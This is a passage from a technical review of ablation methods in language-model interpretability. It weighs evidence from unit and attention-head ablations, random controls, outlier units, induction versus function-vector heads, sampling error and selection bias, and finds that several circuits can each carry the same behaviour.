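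Large activations alone don't give a unit a high rank, which weakens part of this objection. The localiser ranks units by t, not by the raw difference between their average activations on sentences and non-words. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both that difference and its standard error by 20, so t stays the same. The localiser also reads activations only at the final token, while massive activations appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters. An outlier can still rank high if its value is nearly constant, because a small but consistent difference between sentences and non-words then gives it a large t.

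The random controls do not settle why removing so few units disables a model. If a model has only a few critical outliers, a random 1% of units will usually miss them all, while the targeted 1% might include every one. A fairer control would use random units with activations as large as those of the selected units.

In their grammar study, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a control that tested more directly for outliers. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser separately on two halves of this material. If outliers ranked high whatever the labels, they would appear in both selections. The two selections shared 1.03% of their units, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance. Even three units that always ranked in the top 1% would have raised the overlap to about 1.3% in a typical model, so this is good evidence that the localiser does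 not select outliers regardless of content.

The shuffled-label test does not show that the selected sets are free of outliers. With the real labels, an outlier might respond consistently to ungrammatical sentences, and zeroing it could break the whole model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report how much the shuffled-label sets overlap, but not how much damage ablating them does. They also tested their own localiser, not the one that contrasts sentences with non-words.

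No unit in any model ranks in the top 1% for all 67 grammatical phenomena, though an outlier that the localiser always picked would. But one unit in Gemma ranks there for 52 of them, and Gemma also lost the most accuracy after ablation. It would be worth checking whether that unit is an outlier.

Han and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some components are specific to language. They score each MLP neuron by the difference between its activations on two versions of a problem, multiplied by its estimated influence on the answer, so a nearly constant outlier scores close to zero. Ablating the top-scoring neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks from other domains by less than half a point. Breaking the model generally would have lowered accuracy substantially in the other domains too. This result concerns MLP neurons in much larger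 models, so it does not show that AlKhamissi and colleagues' units are equally specific.

Hanna and colleagues found mixed evidence in their own search for a language network. In five models, they looked for circuits, small subnetworks that can still perform a task when the rest of the model receives activations from a contrasting input. The median overlap between two circuits for tasks about linguistic form, such as agreement, was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for tasks such as recalling facts. But circuits for form were somewhat better at performing one another's tasks than at performing tasks of the other type. Language may therefore rely on related mechanisms without having a single dedicated network.

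Hanna and colleagues' objection may still apply to the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated. One could test this by excluding the outliers from the selected set and repeating the ablation. If most of the damage remained, outliers could not be the main cause.

### How often does a random set hit a critical unit?

Outliers could also affect the random control. Suppose that a model has m critical units and that losing any one of them does serious damage. A random set containing a fraction f of all units misses a given unit with probability 1 − f, and misses all m with probability of about (1 − f)^m. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

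P = 1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Critical units (m) | f = 0.125% | f = 0.5% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 8.6% | 37% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 18% | 64% |

Twenty may seem a lot, but a single outlier coordinate that persists through 20 layers counts as 20 units.

This might explain why Gemma 2B lost 9.5 points when a random 1% of its units was removed. If a model has 20 critical units (m = 20), there is a 45% chance that at least one of the control's three random draws includes one of them. But if all ten models had 20 critical units, four or five models would be expected to have such a draw, and only Gemma 2B shows a large drop. Either most models have only three or four units this critical, or removing one usually does little damage.

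The same reasoning might help to explain why damage from random removal rose so steeply in the grammar study, from 1.68 points at 1% to 12.72 at 5%. With m = 20, the chance of at least one hit grows only 3.5-fold, so hits could account for all of the damage only if each damaging draw did about 9 points of damage at 1% and about 20 at 5%. Multiple hits could explain this difference, because the chance of two or more grows about 16-fold, from 1.7% to 26%. The measured increase is therefore plausible if each further hit makes the damage worse.

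The formula assumes that removing one critical neuron is enough to disable a model, whereas Qin and colleagues' small Llama models collapsed only when all four critical neurons were removed. A random 5% of neurons would include all four about six times in a million. However, zeroing a single unit may remove the outputs of several critical neurons at once if they all write to the same coordinate.

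Qin and colleagues' random controls give some support to the idea that a few unlucky draws cause most of the harm. The researchers drew 100 random sets of 1,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, each about 0.8% of the total. Ablating a set raised perplexity from 17.9 to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 between draws. The average and standard deviation would be nearly the same if a fifth of the draws raised perplexity to about 500 and the rest had no effect. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, by contrast, the average was 20.5 and the standard deviation only 0.3, so no draw can have done much more harm than the others.

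The explanation is still untested for Gemma 2B. A researcher could test it by repeating the random ablation with outlier coordinates excluded from the draw and checking whether the 9.5-point drop disappears.

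## Do attention heads behave the same way?

Ablating attention heads gives much the same pattern as ablating units. Removing a small selected set does great damage, and random removal can do as much at larger fractions. But a model has far fewer heads than units and each head does much more, so the damage increases in larger steps. The gap between targeted and random removal may also peak at a larger fraction. In a comparison of 17 models, it was widest when an eighth of all heads were removed.

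### Few heads, each of them large

In Llama 3 8B, a single head is already about 0.1% of all heads. A head can add any combination of 128 vectors to the residual stream, whereas an MLP neuron can add only multiples of a single vector. Heads are also the only components that move information between tokens, so removing one can take away a whole step of a computation.

Even so, models can work without many of their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a translation model and BERT, an early language model. Each head held 6.25% of its attention layer's parameters in the translation model and about 8.3% in BERT. They ranked the heads by importance and removed the least important first, 10% of the total at a time. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance. *Induction Heads as an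 Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that Bansal and colleagues later removed up to 70% of the heads in a 66-billion-parameter model with little decline in performance.

These results provide little evidence about targeted ablation, which removes the highest-ranked heads first. A model that performs well without the bottom 40% of its heads may still fail without the top 1%.

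### Induction heads at 1% and 3%

Much of the evidence on small head ablations concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Researchers have linked two kinds of head to this ability. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "vintage cars" appears in a text, for example, the head leads the model to predict "cars" the next time "vintage" appears. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the outputs of several such heads to the model's computation can make it perform the task without any examples.

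Crosbie and Shutova tested induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average values. One percent is 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The tasks used arbitrary labels, so the model had to learn them from the examples. In one task, it labeled letter sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and sequences without the pattern as "Bar". In others, it labeled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The prompts contained 10 examples for tasks with two labels and 20 for tasks with four. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for each type of task, in percentage points.

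| Model | Task | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Letter patterns | 27.5 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, two labels | 3.9 | 0.4 | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, four labels | 24.3 | 3.6 | 38.3 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | Letter patterns | 16.0 | 1.2 | 17.2 | 4.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, two labels | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.7 | −0.2 |
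| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, four labels | 5.8 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 5.0 |

In every row, removing targeted heads lowers accuracy several times as much as removing random ones, but the effect of removing 3% of heads instead of 1% depends heavily on the task. In InternLM2, removing the 46 additional heads barely affects accuracy on the letter patterns, although it is still 60–73% and could fall further. Removing the same heads adds 25 points to the drop on word pairs with four labels. In Llama, a study that used only two-label word pairs and removed only 1% of heads would have found a small effect. The intact model scores 99.4% on those tasks, so removing the first ten heads may make many correct answers less probable without changing the model's output.

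Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains on ordinary language tasks from seeing ten examples instead of none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8%, and removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

Crosbie and Shutova also ran a test that disabled only part of what the selected heads do, which partly avoids the coarseness of removing whole heads. They left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the letter patterns by 24.2 points in Llama and 17.1 in InternLM2, close to the effect of removing the heads entirely. They concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning.

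### Protecting the function-vector heads

A head can behave like an induction head and also carry a function vector, and removing such a head does not show which role mattered. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) separated the two roles in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They scored every head for both roles. For induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly the head attended, during the repeat, to the token that came right after the current token's first occurrence. For function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

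The study used 26 tasks to identify the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the ablations, with ten examples in each prompt. It removed between 1% and 20% of heads by mean ablation. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other heads gave similar results.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top heads of each kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

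Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top heads on each score. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. As the fraction of heads removed grew, the accuracy curve for induction heads converged with the one for function-vector heads.

The correlation between the scores explains the convergence. If a typical function-vector head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, removing the top 5–10% of heads by induction score begins to remove function-vector heads too. In a model with 1,024 heads, this happens after roughly 51 to 102 removals. Beyond that point, the two ablations increasingly remove the same heads.

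The second set of ablations used what Yin and Steinhardt call ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next-ranked induction head instead. When removing function-vector heads, they also skipped the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two types of head grew with model size.

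In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. However, it has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is one head, and removing 1% is impossible. Larger models do not always have more heads. Pythia 410M has 384, but Pythia 1B has only 128 because each of its heads is four times as wide. Removing 1% means removing about four heads from Pythia 410M and one from Pythia 1B.

These results weaken the evidence for induction from Crosbie and Shutova's 1% and 3% ablations. They selected heads by induction score alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. Comparing the results with ablations of random heads from the same layers cannot rule this out. The problem is probably worse at 3% than at 1%, because a larger set is more likely to include function-vector heads. At 1%, excluding the top function-vector heads might not have changed the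 set. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, excluding one set from the other removes no heads.

Blocking the attention pattern does not show whether the selected heads matter as induction heads or as function-vector heads. The block stopped them from attending to the labels of earlier examples, and function-vector heads may depend on those labels too. The safest reading is that a few heads with strong induction scores matter a great deal for these tasks, and that either role could be part of the reason.

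The two studies also used different kinds of task. To recognise "X H X H", a model has to notice repeated tokens, which induction heads are good at. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word, require an answer that does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also found that function-vector heads are important for such tasks. Both studies could therefore be right about their own tasks. Repeating the exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's models and letter patterns would test this directly.

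The results also depend on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier research on induction heads often used the difference between a model's loss at the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much the extra context helps. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

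Training can also change how much removing induction heads lowers performance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional 3-billion-parameter model with two alternatives trained on the same text. One started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and the other ran a block of layers twice. Removing top-ranked induction heads lowered performance on tasks with examples in the prompt more in both alternatives than in the conventional model. In the grown model, most of the strong induction heads came from heads that formed early and were then copied along with their layers.

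### Five heads out of 1,024

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects from removing fewer heads. They searched for the heads whose removal most damages a given ability, rather than looking for a known mechanism.

Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 1,024 evaluations. Bair and colleagues used 100. In each, they set about 2% of the heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. They then fitted the equation

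accuracy = b + sum of x(j) over the removed heads + error,

where b is the baseline and x(j) is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fitting method, Lasso regression, pushes most of the estimates to zero. This suits a case where only a few heads matter, and it is the idea behind compressed sensing, which recovers a signal with few nonzero parts from few measurements. The researchers then removed the five heads with the most negative estimates.

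Those five heads are 0.49% of the total. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for five random heads. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0. With mean values instead of zeros, the drop on GSM8K was 36.3 points, so the choice of replacement made little difference here.

For one selection of heads, Bair and colleagues also give the result after each removal:

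| Heads removed | Share of heads | GSM8K accuracy | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.5% | – |
| 1 | 0.10% | 50.4% | 28.1 |
| 2 | 0.20% | 47.8% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.29% | 44.7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 38.9% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.49% | 30.1% | 8.8 |

Removing the first head causes more than half of the loss. From the second head onward, the harm from each removal grows, which suggests that the heads interact or that the ranking is imperfect. When the task was writing Python programs, removing the first head lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and removing all five lowered it by 16.0.

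The search gives noisy estimates because each head is removed in only about two of the 100 random sets, which each contain 2% of the heads. On average, only a third of its top five heads matched those found by testing every head separately. Two heads that earlier research had linked to arithmetic account for most of the damage, and the others vary.

The equation also assumes that the effects of removing individual heads add up, so the method is good at finding heads that matter individually but poor at finding backup heads. Any given pair of heads would be removed together in only about one random set in 2,500, so a sample of 100 sets would almost never include a set missing both.

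Some heads are important for nearly everything. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and found three in Llama-3.1-8B, all in the first two layers. Removing one lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2% and on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. Without it, the model often just repeated a sentence from its own reasoning. Removing this one head, 0.1% of the total, did more damage than removing the five mathematics heads together.

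The researchers filtered out universal heads before testing the five, which partly explains the small loss on general benchmarks. Another set of five heads whose removal ruins GSM8K would not necessarily be specific to mathematics.

Like critical units, universal heads make random controls erratic, because a random draw occasionally includes one. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that removing one selected head from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 1.4%. As a control, the study removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the first, rose by 1.8 with the second, and fell by 45.4 with the third. The study draws no conclusion about the selected head, because the control was too small and the model might only have stopped giving its answers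 in the required format.

### What happens when the number of heads varies

Other studies also differ widely in how much the first few removals matter. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one induction head had little effect on the ability to recognise patterns, but removing more than three disabled it, as one would expect if the heads can replace one another. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removing the top two previous-token heads brought a conventionally trained model's accuracy close to zero. These heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads depend on them for information. Two models trained to rely less on copying lost accuracy more gradually.

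*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads for each of several roles in logical reasoning. In Qwen3, removing these heads did clearly more harm than removing random ones, however many were removed. In Llama 3.1, the damage levelled off by eight heads, so removing more could not show whether the roles differed. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply even when the removed heads had none of the roles. Testing only one number of heads would therefore have been more informative for some models than for others.

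Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) show how the gap can close and even reverse in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave models lists of 14 letters to repeat in order, with earlier lists as examples. The table gives the probability that a model, after recalling one letter, recalls the next one in the list. Each cell lists the result for induction heads first, then for random heads.

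| Heads removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.00 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen model has 784 heads. Removing any 10 of them makes no difference. Removing 50 (6.4%) gives what looks like conclusive evidence that the task depends on induction heads, but at 100 (12.8%), removing random heads does more harm than removing induction heads. The results vary widely between prompts, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 1.00 to 0.00 in the random control is too large to dismiss.

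In a separate experiment on next-token predictions, Bajaj and colleagues removed up to 300 heads. The reported values for removing 200 and 300 random heads are identical to five decimal places in all four base models. That is hard to explain if the second ablation really removed 100 more heads, so the results at the upper end of that range deserve little weight.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on where the gap peaks. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They ranked the heads in several ways, set them to zero in ranked order, and compared the accuracy with the average accuracy after five random ablations of the same size.

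| Heads removed first | Largest gap, in points | Fraction removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Heads that represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Heads that most resemble human brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Heads that attend to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |

These peaks come much later than the one for grammar units, where the gap was already shrinking by the time 5% of units were removed. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. Part of the gap may also reflect something other than lost pattern recognition. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 function-vector heads (2.44%) lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and removing 800 (15.6%) lowered it to zero. A model that had only lost the pattern should still guess right a quarter of the time, so the drop from 25% to zero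 probably comes from answers that are systematically wrong or unusable.

The study also shows that removing random heads at these fractions can lower accuracy substantially. Pinier and colleagues found many heads that attend mainly to the symbol that differs from the rest, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing 800 of these from Llama-3.1-70B left accuracy at 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. Removing a selected set can therefore do less damage than removing a random one, presumably because a random set is more likely to include important heads.

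Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found the same kind of reversal when they removed every possible number of heads up to half the model. They tested everyday reasoning, such as whether a person who turns around is still south of Chicago, and measured how closely a model's answers matched people's. Some heads responded mostly to a problem's content, such as whether it mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others mostly to its abstract structure, such as "north" or "south". Removing content heads reduced the match quickly, even when only a few were removed, while removing abstract heads reduced it less than removing random ones. The differences between the effects of removing content, abstract, and random heads also changed with the number removed, so no single fraction could describe them.

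A study that removes a large share of the heads can also run out of heads for its control, which rarely happens with units. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* grouped heads by how strongly they communicate with one another and removed the group that contained most of the induction heads. In Pythia 2.8B, that group has 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers have too few other heads to form a random set of the same size, so no control matched by layer is possible.

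## When does a small ablation give a false answer?

A small ablation gives a false negative when the removed components matter but the score hardly changes. This can happen when backup components hide the loss until the ablation removes them too. A small ablation gives a false positive when researchers take a small drop in the score as evidence that the components carry the behaviour, but the drop has another cause. Other errors come from the code, the measure of damage, the number of test items and the way researchers select the components.

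*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines several of these problems in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, so one head is 0.7% of the total. In the main task, the input was four random words followed by the first three again, and the correct next word was the fourth. Huang used 100 of these sequences to select heads and another 100 to test them.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

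Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which gives another 768 numbers to add to the residual stream. To remove a head, the code has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication, because afterwards every number mixes the output of all 12 heads. The two lists have the same length, so code that zeroes the same 64 positions in the second list runs without an error. But it removes a small piece of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's in place.

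Huang found this mistake in an existing program and compared its results with those of a correct ablation. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057. None of the five heads ranked most important by the faulty code were in the correct top five, which is also the most likely result for five heads picked at random. A study with this mistake can therefore miss the important heads and report unimportant ones instead. The results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. An automatic test can catch the error by checking that the ablation changes the intended 64 inputs to the output matrix and no others.

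### Damage that accuracy misses

GPT-2 small scores 99.5% on the copying task and 0.0% on simple addition problems. An ablation therefore cannot lower accuracy on addition, and on copying it can greatly reduce the model's confidence without lowering accuracy.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The intact model averages −0.83 nats on copying, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the top five heads lowers the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. That would reduce the probability to about 29%, at which the correct answer could still be the model's first choice. The average loss was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of five heads had an average loss as large as that of the top five. These figures average the effects of removing one head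 at a time, so they do not show what removing all five together would do.

Ablation can also lower log-probability on the addition problems, but the drop is weak evidence about arithmetic because the intact model could not add either. Its log-probability on these problems averages −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%.

A null result is more convincing if the same test detects damage from other ablations. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports such a case in Geneformer, a transformer trained on data from individual cells. Zeroing up to 50 of the heads that best matched known regulatory links between genes caused no significant loss, while zeroing random heads did. The measure could therefore detect damage, though backups could still explain why the top-ranked heads seemed unimportant.

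### How large is the sampling error?

Researchers test the intact and the ablated model on the same items, so only the items on which the two models differ provide evidence of a change. If b is the share of items that the ablated model newly gets wrong, c the share it newly gets right, and n the number of items, then

drop = b − c,

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

An ablation might change a model's answers from right to wrong on 20 of 500 sentence pairs (4%) and from wrong to right on 10 (2%). Accuracy then drops by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly −0.1 to 4.1. If the ablation were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, 30 changed answers would split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence of any damage.

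Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would make the result look even less certain, with a standard error of 2.6 points if the intact accuracy were 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation for this reason. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this calculation to 40 comparisons between language models and found that the typical comparison needed less than half as many items as the unpaired formula required.

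A study of this size can easily miss a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.1 points in this example. It would miss a true drop of 2 points more than half the time, and would need nearly 1,200 pairs to detect one reliably. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example with 200 items, 35 of which changed, where the smallest reliably detectable difference is 8.3 points. A report of "no significant difference" from a test of that size is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

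Testing many behaviours separately increases the risk of false positives. Suppose an ablation has no real effect on any of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs but changes 6% of the answers at random. With 500 pairs from each set, about three of the 67 sets would show a drop of 2 points or more. Averaging over all 67 sets reduces the standard error to about 0.13 points if the pairs are independent. BLiMP generates its pairs from templates, so they are probably not independent, which would make the true error larger.

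Even when the standard error is very small, the choice of random components still adds uncertainty. In the grammar study, DeepSeek 7B's drop would be large compared with an error of 0.13 points, but removing random components caused a larger drop on average.

A control can change how a small drop in accuracy looks. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier claim that a few MLP neurons control a model's tendency to make up answers. In Gemma 3 4B, their localiser selected nine of 348,160 neurons (0.003%). Suppressing them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, only 1.0 point higher.

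Cavus and colleagues conclude that the nine neurons have a greater causal effect than random ones. However, their significance test (p < 0.001) compares the suppressed model with the intact one, not with the random control. Doubling the nine neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy. A general disturbance of the model explains these results at least as well as a specific effect of the nine neurons.

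### Choosing and testing on the same items

A researcher who ablates every head separately and keeps those with the largest measured drops is selecting partly for chance. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads matters, and that each measured drop has an independent standard error of 1.1 points. The highest-ranked head would still show a drop of about 2.9 points, and the top five would average about 2.4. With 1,024 heads, the highest-ranked one would show a drop of about 3.6 points. On new items, the expected drop for each of these heads would be zero.

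Statisticians call it "double dipping" to select and test on the same data. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, traces warnings about it to the 1940s. Comparing the selected heads with random ones doesn't solve the problem, because the random heads weren't picked for their results on those items. Even when the selected heads matter, their measured effects tend to be too large.

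Testing on held-out items removes this bias. Huang measured the 0.412 nats on the 100 sequences not used in the selection, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a model with 784 heads. The researchers first ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant information, then ablated only the top 32 on one set of prompts. From these they chose eight heads, 1% of the total, and tested them on 256 new prompts. Ablating these eight did much more harm than ablating control heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size.

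### A real effect with the wrong interpretation

An effect that holds up on new items can still be a false positive about what the components do. Huang tested this by subtracting the five heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which means that removing a head also harmed addition by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large in 7.8% of draws (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, although removing the five heads again harmed copying far more than removing the controls did.

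The heads clearly matter when GPT-2 small copies a word, but there is no good evidence that they matter for copying in particular. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect most later processing. Addition is a poor comparison task because the model cannot do it, so a better task might have given a clearer answer. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did have a specific effect on copying, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

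Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that passed a random control and a held-out test but showed no sign of carrying the relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons reduced the margin between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones barely changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

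Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly moved. The neurons have nearly the same activations on every question, so they seem to supply a constant that the model needs, not information about a particular capital. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have concluded that these neurons store capitals. Losing 27% of the margin does not change any answers, so measuring only accuracy would have led to the false conclusion that the neurons have no effect.

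### Chinese neurons without English ones?

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* audited 17 models. Removing Chinese-selective neurons caused selective harm in all of them, but removing English-selective neurons caused no reliable selective harm in 12. The audit repeated the Chinese ablation with 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of neurons and found a stable effect, so that result does not depend on which of these fractions is used. The lack of a reliable English effect in the 12 models is harder to interpret.

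Those 12 models may still have English-selective neurons, because the audit tested each language on only 12 sentences and could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the "English" neurons raised the loss by 4.2 more on Chinese than on English, but even this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The localiser may also have chosen the wrong neurons. In nine models, the researchers repeated the selection, ranking neurons by the difference in their activation between the two languages. The English effect was then significant in seven of the nine. The first method had found it in only five of 17 models, so at least two models gained a significant English effect when the ranking changed. The Chinese effect, which had seemed completely reliable, was now significant in only seven of the nine.

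The audit also adds the selective harm to Chinese from removing Chinese neurons to the selective harm to English from removing English neurons. This sum is significantly positive in all 17 models, but a large Chinese effect can make it positive by itself. In Llama 3.1 70B, the Chinese effect is 8.8 and the English effect is −4.2, so the sum is 4.6. A positive sum is evidence that the two sets differ, but it does not show that the English set is selective for English.

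### More than one answer

Even a large, reproducible and specific effect does not show that the selected set is the only one that matters. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this in Mamba-2, which is not a transformer. Its heads update a compressed summary of the text read so far, one token at a time, instead of attending to earlier tokens.

Jiang and Zhang used two methods to select heads that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. With one, they chose specialists, which respond to this marker but not to other boundaries such as line breaks. With the other, they chose the heads with the highest activations. Each set had 251 heads in a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 254 in a 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 8% and 5% of the total. The two sets shared only 11 heads in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one, no more than expected by chance for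 sets of that size.

The table shows how much zeroing each set raised the loss (in nats) on the first eight tokens of a text, minus the effect of zeroing the same number of random heads.

| Heads set to zero | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Highest activations | 3.22 | 2.40 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | 0.82 |
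| Highest activations without the shared heads | 2.01 | −0.16 |

In the larger model, a researcher could have found either set, seen a clear effect, and reported that set as the mechanism. The two sets have similar effects partly because they share a few heads, and removing those heads alone does considerable damage. With the shared heads excluded, only one set still does more harm than random heads when removed, and which one depends on the model. The best evidence for two separate sets comes from the larger model's predictions of line breaks, where both sets still had clear effects without the shared heads (6.58 and 1.68 nats).

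Yavuz found similar alternatives within small groups of neurons in three transformers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step made a model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the correct one, "Scar". This happened in 28 of 32 cases, each case being one question in one model. In 17 of the 28, two smaller groups with no neurons in common each had the same effect alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data.

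Such alternatives exist partly because many neurons carry similar signals. In the study of hallucination neurons, 19 of the 22 neurons that the localiser selected had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it did not select. When several neurons are nearly interchangeable, small changes in the data can determine which one the localiser selects.

Circuit studies, which select connections between components, find the same lack of uniqueness in transformers. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models. Repeated runs gave different circuits, but the differences did not correspond to different computations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's answers if their contributions are similar enough. Removing only one might then do little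 harm, giving a false negative.

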